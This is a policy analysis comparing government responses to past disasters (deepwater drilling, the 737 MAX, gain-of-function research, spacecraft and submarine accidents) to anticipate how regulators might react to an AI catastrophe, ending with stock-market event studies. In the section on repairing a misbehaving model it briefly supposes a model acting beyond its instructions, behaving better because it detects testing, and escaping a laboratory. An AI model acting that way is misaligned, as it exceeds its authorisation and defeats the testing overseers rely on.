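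An airliner is large, expensive and impossible to copy in secret. Guards can control the few places where people board it, and a locked door protects the cockpit. A company can similarly control access to an AI model that it keeps on its own servers, because users need an account that the company can monitor or close. Checks on users would be a plausible answer to an attack through such an account, so the response to 11 September is a fairly good guide to how governments would react.

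Model weights are closer to a pathogen. An employee could steal a sample of anthrax and grow more of it, and GAO found that available technology made it difficult to control inventories of biological agents. Weights are even easier to copy and move, since every copy is exact and can be sent abroad in minutes. Rules modelled on the select agent programme would require background checks on a developer's staff and secure storage of the weights, which would make frontier development more expensive but still allow it.

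Biosecurity rules also have to deal with information that can be copied. The select agent rules cover living organisms and some synthetic genetic material, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that they cover such material only when it is a whole genome. An AI rule that named particular models could leave a similar gap, because developers can alter a model or train a smaller one to imitate it.

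Controls like airport checkpoints and laboratory registers would not help with a model whose developer has published its weights, because strangers would already hold copies and could remove the safeguards. Governments could still watch or restrict the powerful chips needed to run large models, but smaller models run on ordinary computers. After a mass-casualty attack with a published model, checking users would do little to prevent another. Governments would be more likely to ban the publication of later models, and to argue about whether anyone should train a model that would be so dangerous if it leaked. The American government had a similar argument about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and temporarily paused funding for some of them.

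## Temporary bans on drilling, aircraft and pathogen research

Since 2010, the American government has stopped several risky activities outright. It banned new deepwater oil wells after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, paused virus research, and grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. How long such a ban lasts depends partly on its exit condition, which is what has to happen before the government lifts it. This can be a date, a repair or the adoption of new rules.

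### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a BP well set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed 11 workers, and the well leaked oil for 87 days. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on new wells in water deeper than 500 feet. The moratorium idled 33 rigs but let existing wells keep producing, so it limited the industry's growth more than its existing business.

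Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued in June. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium (*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, 2010). According to ELR's summary of the ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), he found no evidence that Salazar had weighed environmental safety against the policy of making leases available, or had considered any alternative. The judge accepted that the record supported new safety rules, but he objected to treating every deepwater rig as an imminent danger because one had failed.

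An agency that halted frontier AI development after one company's model caused a disaster could lose in court for the same reason. It would have to explain why other companies' models were dangerous too. A moratorium that Congress passed would be harder to challenge on those grounds.

The court order made the government rewrite the ban, but the rigs stayed idle. On 12 July, Salazar issued a second moratorium with more supporting evidence, defined by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. It was due to expire on 30 November, but he lifted it on 12 October. PBS's *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling* (2010) reports that the administration had been under pressure from business leaders. Another legal challenge was pending, and the midterm elections were less than a month away, according to an Associated Press report that the Society of Environmental Journalists (2010) relayed.

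Environmental groups accused the White House of giving in to political pressure, according to The Washington Times (2010). In NRDC's *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the group's director said the ban should stay until investigators knew what had caused the spill. A lawyer quoted in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* made the same case by comparing the rigs to a fleet of jetliners after a crash.

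The October decision, described in the Department of the Interior's *Salazar* announcement, required each operator to show that it could get containment equipment to a blowout promptly. It did not require proof that the operator's wells would never blow out, which would have taken companies longer to provide.

Meeting that condition still took months. The first permit for a well of the kind the moratorium had covered came on 28 February 2011, after industry groups had built containment systems and Feldman had ordered the department to decide on delayed applications. In practice, the ban therefore lasted nine months, twice as long as it did officially. *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* (Daly, 2010) reports that even drilling in shallow water slowed.

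### What the spill changed

The old regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had collected revenue from drilling while enforcing safety rules. Salazar broke it up, and from October 2011 separate bureaus handled leasing and safety. The House of Representatives passed a broad drilling reform bill in July 2010, but the Senate never did. In 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which sends 80% of the water-pollution penalties from the spill to restoring the Gulf's environment and economy but does not restrict drilling. BP later agreed to pay $5.5 billion in such penalties, so the law was worth about $4.4 billion to the region.

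The main technical reform, a well control rule, took until April 2016. It set stricter standards for blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency. The Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened parts of it again in 2023. An AI safety standard written by an agency could change just as easily with the party in power.

Gulf oil output fell from roughly 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to about 1.25 million in 2013, partly because fewer new wells were replacing declining ones. It passed the 2010 level in 2016. By 2024 it was 1.77 million, according to *Gulf of America oil and natural gas production expected to remain stable* (2025), a report from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The 2025 average was 1.897 million, just below the 2019 record of 1.898 million, according to Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), a blog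 that tracks the agency's revisions. Output in February 2026 was 1.931 million.

After the spill, people in counties that depended heavily on the offshore industry became more likely than others to support drilling. This finding comes from Bishop's dissertation, *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion*, which used a panel survey with 12 rounds between 2008 and 2010. Bishop argues that a focusing event can make people think about their own economic interests. An AI disaster could have this effect in towns with large data centres and among workers whose employers rely on AI.

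### Grounding one aircraft model

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and much of the world followed. In the United States, the FAA did not ground the model until 13 March, two days after China.

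The ban covered only the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines could still fly older 737s and every Airbus, and Boeing could still design and build aircraft. Boeing kept making the MAX for most of 2019 and parked about 400 that it could not deliver. The ban on flights eventually led it to suspend MAX production in January 2020, though no regulator had ordered it to.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it began. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to make the specified corrections, complete new pilot training and carry out maintenance before each aircraft flew again. Boeing had first expected to finish the software within weeks, but testing in June 2019 uncovered another problem with the flight computers, and regulators widened their review. Victims' families were still critical when the grounding ended, and some alleged that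 the FAA was too close to Boeing, according to Flying (2020).

Other countries decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly again. The European regulator cleared it in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A company whose AI model caused a disaster might likewise be able to offer it again in the United States years before it could do so elsewhere.

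Congress passed a certification law in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over company employees who approve designs on its behalf. The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which new aircraft would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss it, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

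In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft, specified how to inspect them, and let them fly again about three weeks later. It also capped MAX production at 38 a month, and the cap lasted far longer than the grounding. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after extensive reviews of Boeing's production lines. In May 2026 it supported a second increase, to 47 (AviationPros). According to AirInsight (2026), the FAA had already dropped the fixed cap that March and chosen to monitor Boeing's performance instead.

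The production cap lasted 21 months and the grounding three weeks, probably largely because a mechanic can check a door plug in hours, while it takes many months to find out whether a factory has become reliable. The cap was also easier for Boeing to tolerate, since it was building fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of that time.

### The pause on virus research

Gain-of-function research here means altering a pathogen in ways that make it more harmful or help it spread. Of these cases, it is the most similar to frontier AI development, because the government restricted the creation of something new.

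The dispute began in 2011, when scientists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause lasted a year.

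In 2014, federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. Nobody died, and none of these lapses involved gain-of-function research, but they renewed an argument that critics of that research had been making for two years. On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for work likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous in mammals.

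Governments can therefore restrict research that did not cause the accident, if people already distrust it. Recursive self-improvement research could be restricted this way, since a bill before Congress already singles it out. An embarrassing failure in another part of an AI company might be enough to trigger the restrictions.

The pause was narrow. According to Shea's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (2014), the main funding agency sent letters about it to at least 14 institutions with 18 grants or contracts. The agency had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. The government asked privately funded scientists to stop too, but did not require it. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017) gives a later count of 21 affected projects, ten of which received exemptions. Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH),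 thought the other 11 were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended.

The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would end when it adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year, but the process took more than three. An advisory board waited for a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits before making its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own version on 19 December. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause the same day.

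Under the new policy, a panel from across the health department had to review risky proposals before the government funded them. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. His caution looks justified, because Epstein found that the department reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the safer parts of a third, and rejected the last. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might qualify for review. These respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or most of this work may have gone unreviewed.

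COVID-19 revived the dispute, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan that did related research with American money. Epstein says there is still no definitive evidence either way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days. The White House missed that deadline (Reason, 2025) and approved the policy only in July 2026.

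The new US policy bars federal funding for research that poses the highest risks without matching benefits, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Borderline projects can receive funding after independent review, and institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the ban does not cover privately funded work, although officials will consider including it.

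The strictest rules came more than five years after the pandemic began, when its cause was still disputed. Supporters of the rules had kept arguing for them, and then a sympathetic president took office.

### How exit conditions affect the length of a ban

| Ban | Length | Breadth | Exit condition | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deepwater wells, 2010 | Four and a half months officially; nine months to the first permit | Exploratory and new wells in deep American waters | New safety rules and access to containment equipment | A separate safety bureau; well control rules that later administrations revised |
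| Boeing 737 MAX flights, 2019 | 20 months in the United States; nearly four years in China | One model, worldwide | An approved repair and new pilot training | The 2020 certification law |
| Boeing 737 MAX production above 38 a month, 2024 | 21 months to the first increase | One model; existing aircraft kept flying after inspection | FAA confidence in Boeing's production | Closer monitoring of Boeing's factories |
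| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | 38 months | 21 federally funded projects, ten of them later exempt | Adoption of a new policy | Reviews of four projects in seven years |
| "Dangerous" gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Since May 2025, with no end date | All federal funding for the prohibited work | None for the prohibited work | Still in force |

A ban tends to be shorter when lifting it depends on a defined repair, because the company can work to complete the repair. Boeing had a strong incentive to put its engineers and money into satisfying the FAA. A repair also lets officials lift the ban without admitting that it was a mistake. Anyone who wants to keep the ban then has to find fault with the repair, which is harder than pointing to the disaster. A ban tends to last longer when lifting it depends on officials adopting a new policy, because they lose little by taking another year.

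The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The 737 MAX had the most clearly defined repair, but its grounding lasted more than twice as long as the deepwater drilling ban. An obvious alternative explanation is that bans end sooner when they cost more money. The drilling ban cost a large industry and its workers income every day, while the gain-of-function pause hurt a few laboratories. If that explanation is right, a halt to frontier AI development would face intense pressure to end within months, whatever its exit condition.

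### Whether a misbehaving AI model has a repair

Some AI failures would be fairly easy to repair. If a hospital gave an agent too much access to its systems, the hospital could remove that access. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm, its developer could add filters and age checks, then test them. A government that restricted either product could specify the fix it required and lift the restriction once that fix was in place.

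A model that acted beyond its instructions would be harder to fix. Engineers could trace the MAX crashes to specific software and a sensor, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and usually nobody can identify the ones responsible. A developer can train the model further until the bad behaviour disappears from tests. But it might return in a situation the tests missed, or the model might have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested. The developer could go back to an older model, but this would not show that the next new one was safe.

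Regulators could accept weaker evidence, such as a passed independent audit or a certain number of hours of testing without a serious failure. Or they could follow the drilling case and require containment, so that a developer would have to show it could detect a misbehaving agent quickly, cut off its access and shut down every copy. Companies could probably do this much sooner than they could explain the original failure, so frontier development might resume within months while the cause was still unknown.

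If officials decided that the danger came from the capabilities themselves, they would have no specific fault to repair. They would need a policy on which capabilities were too dangerous to build, and the gain-of-function case suggests that writing one could take years. Biologists could at least start with a rough definition of a dangerous pathogen as one that spreads easily and causes severe disease. An AI training run can produce abilities its developer did not expect, so a regulator might not know which runs to stop until they had finished.

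## Space and military programmes after fatal accidents

Governments usually own space and weapons programmes or are their main customer, so halting one means restricting their own work, whereas halting drilling or grounding an airliner mostly restricts somebody else's business. Space and weapons programmes are the main evidence for the claim that fatal accidents rarely halt a technology that a state thinks vital.

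Many of them did survive. But several stopped flying for well over a year, and one lost much of its original purpose.

### Three American spacecraft accidents

| | Apollo 1, January 1967 | Challenger, January 1986 | Columbia, February 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Time until the next crewed flight of the programme | 20 to 21 months | 32 months | Almost 30 months |
| Main redesign | Hatch, cabin materials, cabin air on the launch pad | Joint and seal in the booster rockets | Insulating foam on the fuel tank |
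| What the programme lost | $410 million and several months | Commercial and military satellites, a launch site, $12 billion | Its future after 2010 |

The Apollo 1 fire broke out during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen, and the astronauts could not open the inner hatch against the rising pressure. NASA's head, James Webb, said the accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program", according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, although the review board that reported in April had not found the exact source of the fire.

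*Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the lunar spacecraft, explains that NASA recovered quickly partly because an improved version of the spacecraft was already well along in manufacturing. George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, later told Congress that the fire had cost $410 million and delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. The $410 million was less than 2% of Apollo's eventual cost. The schedule before the fire had allowed for a Moon landing by the end of 1968, and astronauts landed in July 1969, still within President Kennedy's deadline.

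NASA paused only crewed flights and kept developing the technology. It launched the first Saturn V, the rocket built for the Moon missions, without a crew in November 1967, while engineers were still rebuilding the cabin.

The Space Shuttle programme changed far more after *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch. On 15 August 1986, President Reagan ordered a replacement shuttle and announced that NASA would stop launching private satellites (Reagan Library, 1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission* called the second decision more significant, because it ended the plan to cover the Shuttle's costs by carrying commercial cargo.

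The Air Force and the intelligence agencies also stopped relying on the Shuttle, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The government abandoned a Shuttle launch site in California before it opened. Even so, the Shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to flight after *Challenger* and the loss of *Columbia*, compared with 24 before that first accident.

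The effects of the safety reforms faded over those years. A presidential commission had recommended a NASA safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety organisation. The board found that by 2003 schedule pressure and a "silent safety program" had returned.

The Space Shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth after foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. The next Shuttle flew 907 days later, according to the encyclopedia article *STS-114*. By then, President George W. Bush had already announced that the fleet would retire.

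### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people aboard. The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It never learned the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the Navy believes at least one brazed pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During *Thresher*'s last period in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found 14% of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard.

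Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. It doesn't cover fire, weapons or the reactor. Shipyards must keep signed records of materials, workmanship and tests for the life of the submarine, and independent auditors check them.

The United States lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. *USS Thresher* (2023), from NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, still gave the same count. Better designs and training must explain some of the improvement. *Scorpion* isn't clear evidence for SUBSAFE, because NAVSEA describes the cause of the loss as unknown and Sullivan thought SUBSAFE would not have prevented it.

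SUBSAFE also had a period of decline. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that people had grown complacent from past success and begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy caught the problem through its own audits and an independent safety office before another submarine sank, whereas NASA learned of a similar decline from the *Columbia* investigation.

The Navy kept building nuclear submarines throughout. SUBSAFE is still encouraging for people who want AI safety rules, because the Navy restricted a weapon it badly wanted without knowing exactly why it had failed. However, no test of whether an AI model will stay under control is as reliable as an inspector's test of a pipe joint.

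### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. Bolkcom (2005), in *V-22 Osprey Tilt-Rotor Aircraft*, recounts how Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, tried to cancel it between 1989 and 1992. He thought it too expensive for a job helicopters could do, but Congress kept funding it. Three crashes during development killed 30 people, seven in 1992 and 23 in 2000.

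The last of these crashes, in December 2000, changed the politics of the Osprey programme "overnight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cutbacks, Cancellation Possible for Osprey*. The Pentagon was already looking for programmes to cut, and a squadron commander soon admitted falsifying maintenance records. The Marine Corps grounded the fleet. In April 2001 an expert panel found many faults but nothing inherently wrong with tilting rotors, and advised the Pentagon to cut production to the "bare minimum" while engineers fixed the aircraft.

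The Pentagon then bought about a dozen Ospreys a year instead of the planned 28, just enough to keep suppliers in business. Test flights resumed in May 2002 after a 17-month pause, and the aircraft entered service in 2007. A government that wanted to pause frontier AI without losing the industry could similarly bar larger training runs while paying developers to keep their staff and data centres.

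At least 35 more service members have died in Osprey crashes since 2007, according to The Cipher Brief's *New Reports Reveal Years of Unaddressed Osprey Safety Risks*. Four crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 people and led the Pentagon to ground all its Ospreys for three months (Stars and Stripes, 2025). In December 2025, GAO counted 28 unresolved serious or medium safety risks, with a median age of about nine years. The Navy does not expect to finish the repairs until 2033 or 2034.

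None of this ended the Osprey programme. The Marine Corps received the last of its 359 Ospreys in July 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*). It plans to fly them until at least 2055, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (*Thủy quân lục chiến Mỹ nhận chiếc MV-22B Osprey cuối cùng*). The military kept flying the aircraft because it depended on them, but that dependence didn't lead to quick fixes for their known faults. An army that relied on an AI model might tolerate the model's faults for just as long.

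### Castle Bravo and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing.

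The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated. The informal halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1963 all three signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also made their leaders more willing to compromise, so the treaty was only partly a result of the Castle Bravo test.

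The Partial Test Ban Treaty left the superpowers free to test underground. The United States carried out about 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992, and both countries went on developing new warheads. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened the public while doing little to hinder the weapons programmes, which helps explain why it has lasted.

Governments could make the same compromise in an AI treaty or law by banning the release of more capable models while letting companies train them and use them internally. This would protect the public from some kinds of accident, but outsiders would see less of what the models could do, and a model that escaped from a laboratory could still do harm.

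### Programmes that did end

Some accidents did help to end the use of a technology. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire as it landed in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people in front of newsreel cameras. Passenger airships never recovered, partly because the United States refused to sell Germany helium, which doesn't burn, and because aeroplanes began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939.

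Governments also wanted airships for strategic purposes. Britain hoped they would connect its empire, but gave them up after the state-built R101 crashed in 1930 and killed 48 people, including the air minister. The US Navy used rigid airships as long-range scouts. After losing the *Akron* in 1933, with 73 deaths, and the *Macon* in 1935, it never built another.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France had paid to develop, had its only fatal crash near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Engineers strengthened its fuel tanks and tyres, and it returned to service in November 2001. Air France and British Airways retired it in 2003, when passengers were scarce and maintenance was getting more expensive. The fleet was small and old, so the crash probably hastened a retirement that was already coming.

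The Space Review's *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle* reports that some staff of the board investigating the *Columbia* accident thought the Shuttle should never fly again. The board instead recommended that NASA recertify the whole vehicle before flying it beyond 2010. Its members expected the International Space Station to be complete by then, and some thought recertification would be so difficult that it would end the programme.

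In January 2004 the Bush administration announced that the Shuttle would retire once the International Space Station was finished. The administration also needed the Shuttle's budget for a new programme to explore the Moon and beyond. The last flight landed in July 2011, more than eight years after the Columbia accident. A future AI law could work the same way, by letting existing development continue until a fixed date and then requiring proof of safety that few companies could supply. But companies would have those years to lobby for an extension, whereas the Shuttle had no private owner to do so.

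The original claim has a selection bias, as these endings show. Anyone who lists vital technologies today is likely to leave out airships, because governments abandoned them. That makes the claim circular, since people call a programme vital partly because it survived. Cheney dismissed the Osprey's mission as "very narrow" in 1989. By 2026 a Marine general could say that commanders plan operations assuming the aircraft will be available. If Congress had agreed with Cheney, few people would remember the Osprey as a strategic programme. A fair test would count how many of the programmes that governments called vital before an accident survived it. The cases here are too few and too famous to replace that count.

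### Why strategic programmes survive

The most obvious reason for a government to continue a programme after a fatal accident is a rival that will not stop. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, which also continued its programme after the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed Soyuz flight in April 1967. When the Cold War ended, NASA lost what the Columbia board called its "most important political underpinning", and the Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power over the following decade. Yet both countries accepted limits in the 1963 nuclear test ban. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so neither had to trust the other very much.

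Officials are also reluctant to abandon a programme they have already paid for, but future work probably matters more than past spending. Past spending did not save Concorde or the Shuttle's launch site in California. Congress had given the Osprey $16.4 billion by 2004, three years before it entered service, but the aircraft also had future work to protect it. The Pentagon chose its minimum order of Ospreys partly to keep subcontractors in business, and they would have lost their next contracts if it had cancelled the aircraft.

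A small group of decision makers can keep a programme going after an accident without first persuading the public. The Navy set its own depth limits after *Thresher* sank and wrote its own safety programme within months. But concentrated authority can also make a programme easier to end. The Bush administration could decide to retire the Shuttle, while Cheney could not cancel the Osprey because Congress controlled the money. The Christian Science Monitor's *After decade of criticism, Marines ground Osprey* called the aircraft "living testimony to the difficulty of stopping military projects".

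People may accept deaths more readily when the victims knew the danger. Gus Grissom, who died in Apollo 1, had said that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life" (quoted by KeepTrack). His remark made it easier for NASA to present continuing the programme as a tribute to the crew. But *Columbia*'s astronauts had also accepted the risk, and their deaths still led to the end of the Shuttle programme.

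Finally, a government may keep using a system after an accident because it has no substitute. NASA resumed Shuttle flights after *Columbia* because no other vehicle could carry the remaining American, European and Japanese parts of the space station. After *Challenger*, the military could use other rockets for its satellites, and it moved them off the Shuttle. But the Bush administration later chose to retire the Shuttle even though it did not yet have a new American spacecraft, and NASA relied on Russia's Soyuz to carry its astronauts until 2020.

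Rivalry fits more of these cases than the other reasons do, since Apollo, nuclear submarines and hydrogen bombs all had a Soviet competitor. But the Osprey had no foreign rival, and it survived because the Marine Corps and Congress wanted it.

### When alarm speeds a technology up

A frightening event can also increase spending on the technology involved. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nobody died, but many Americans concluded that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also deliver a nuclear warhead. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and passed a law to fund science education. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times its pre-launch level.

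After Sputnik, Americans feared falling behind, and slowing down would have put them further behind. A foreign government's cyberattack using its own AI models could produce the same fear by showing what those models could do. So could an accident in a Chinese laboratory, if it revealed an ability that American models lacked. Sputnik is a poor guide to how the government would react if an American company's model caused a disaster in an American city, because the danger would then come from the technology the government was being asked to speed up.

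### How well AI fits

Competition with China makes frontier AI resemble Apollo and the submarine fleet. An American president who stopped training runs could not be sure that Chinese developers had stopped too. Sensors could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what model it is training. An AI agreement like the 1963 test ban treaty would therefore need inspections or controls on chips.

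An AI disaster would probably kill people who had not accepted the risk, such as hospital patients or airline passengers, and their families could sue and campaign. Astronauts and submariners, by contrast, volunteered for dangerous work, and most of the dead in Osprey crashes were members of the armed forces. The islanders and fishermen exposed to fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test are a closer comparison. Their suffering helped to produce a lasting restriction on nuclear testing, but the restriction took nine years and did not stop the development of new weapons.

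Frontier developers are also mostly private companies. Congress funded NASA while the Shuttle was grounded for 32 months, but AI companies could not count on such support and would fight a halt harder. But a halt would be easier to order, because a president could blame a company without admitting that his own government had made a mistake.

Reagan stopped the Shuttle from launching commercial satellites but kept it for government missions. A president could similarly reserve new AI models for the military and a few approved agencies. Chatbot users would notice the restriction at once, but the most capable models would keep improving out of public view.

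## Stock market evidence after corporate disasters

After a disaster, investors trade on how they expect the government to respond before officials have decided what to do. If they expect new rules to make a whole industry less profitable, they pay less for shares even in companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Share prices can therefore give an early measure of how much regulation investors expect, but it is crude because prices also respond to lost customers, lawsuits and unrelated news.

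### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of a disaster from ordinary market movements. They first estimate, from a period before the disaster, how a company's shares usually move with the market as a whole. The simplest version is the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

A share's return is its percentage gain or loss over a day or week. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, so a share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return expected from α, β and the market's movement. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of abnormal returns over a chosen period, called the event window.

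Suppose Company A's model causes a disaster, and Company B sells a competing model. Let α be zero for both companies, and let β be 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B.

| Trading day | Market | A expected | A actual | A abnormal | B expected | B actual | B abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | −1.2% | −16.2% | −15% | −1% | −4% | −3% |
| 2 | −2% | −2.4% | −7.4% | −5% | −2% | −3% | −1% |
| 3 | +1% | +1.2% | +3.2% | +2% | +1% | +2% | +1% |
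| Cumulative | | | | −18% | | | −3% |

Company B's 3% loss is an example of contagion, the spread of losses or blame from the company at fault to the rest of its industry. But the share price shows only the net effect, which may combine a loss and a gain. For example, investors might expect new regulation to reduce B's value by 5% and customers leaving A to increase it by 2%. In a 1992 study of bankruptcy announcements, Lang and Stulz called these the contagion and competitive effects.

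Even if a researcher could isolate the 5%, it could reflect very different forecasts of what governments will do. Investors might be certain of a mild rule that would lower B's value by 5%, or they might see a 10% chance of a ban that would halve it.

### Which rivals lost most

*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 American electric utilities after the 1979 nuclear accident. Five weeks after the accident, their shares had fallen an average of 4% relative to the market, according to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005). Utilities that got at least 20% of their capacity from nuclear power lost 6.6%. Those with reactors from the company that built Three Mile Island lost 6.9%.

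Aktar's own results for Chernobyl are more relevant to regulation. He examined 99 American utilities over the first three trading days after the news and found an average loss of 2.1%. The 37 with no nuclear power had no detectable loss. Utilities with reactors under construction lost 4.5%, and those already in trouble with regulators over their reactors lost 5.6%.

Some utilities belonged to several of these groups, so Aktar also estimated each factor separately. Trouble with regulators accounted for about 2.4 percentage points of loss and unfinished reactors for about 2 points. Each additional ten points of nuclear capacity accounted for only about 0.4 points. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no detectable difference. Investors seem to have worried less about an American Chernobyl than about regulators delaying or refusing approval. This was reasonable, since almost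 all American reactors had a different design from the Soviet one. The closest AI equivalent to a utility with unfinished reactors would be a company that had already committed money to its next large training run.

The working paper *The BP Oil Spill* found a similar pattern after the Deepwater Horizon accident. Heflin and Wallace studied 162 oil and gas companies other than BP and adjusted for the price of oil as well as the market. The group had no statistically significant loss in the first eight trading days, but the 29 companies that drilled offshore in American waters lost 5.7%. The researchers ran the same test on 39 other eight-day periods to check that this wasn't ordinary volatility, and none showed as clear a fall. Four weeks after the fall, the government announced its moratorium on new deepwater wells, so investors had correctly identified the companies most exposed to new restrictions.

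Companies that had published more about their environmental costs and disaster plans lost less value. Among the 29 offshore drillers, those with above-average disclosure lost about 1.5%, and the others about 8%. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) had found the same tendency among chemical companies after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak. Investors may have thought these companies were better prepared for new rules, although companies can also publish plans just to look responsible. Published safety plans might protect AI developers less, since California's SB 53 requires all large developers to publish them.

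*Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* (Blacconiere and Northcut, 1997) found that when Congress passed a 1986 law on cleaning up toxic waste, chemical companies facing larger clean-up costs had worse returns.

A company's rivals can lose market value even when an outsider deliberately causes the harm. After someone poisoned Tylenol painkiller capsules in 1982, shares in other drug companies also fell, according to a study that Heflin and Wallace cite. An attacker's misuse of one AI model could similarly lower other developers' share prices.

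### How long the losses lasted

The Bhopal leak, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in India, killed thousands of people. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) compared Union Carbide's stock with those of American chemical companies that used similar compounds and others that did not. Union Carbide's stock lost about 26% in five trading days, while companies using similar compounds lost 1.9% and the others 1.2%. Twenty trading days after the news, both groups had recovered completely, but Union Carbide was still down about 26%.

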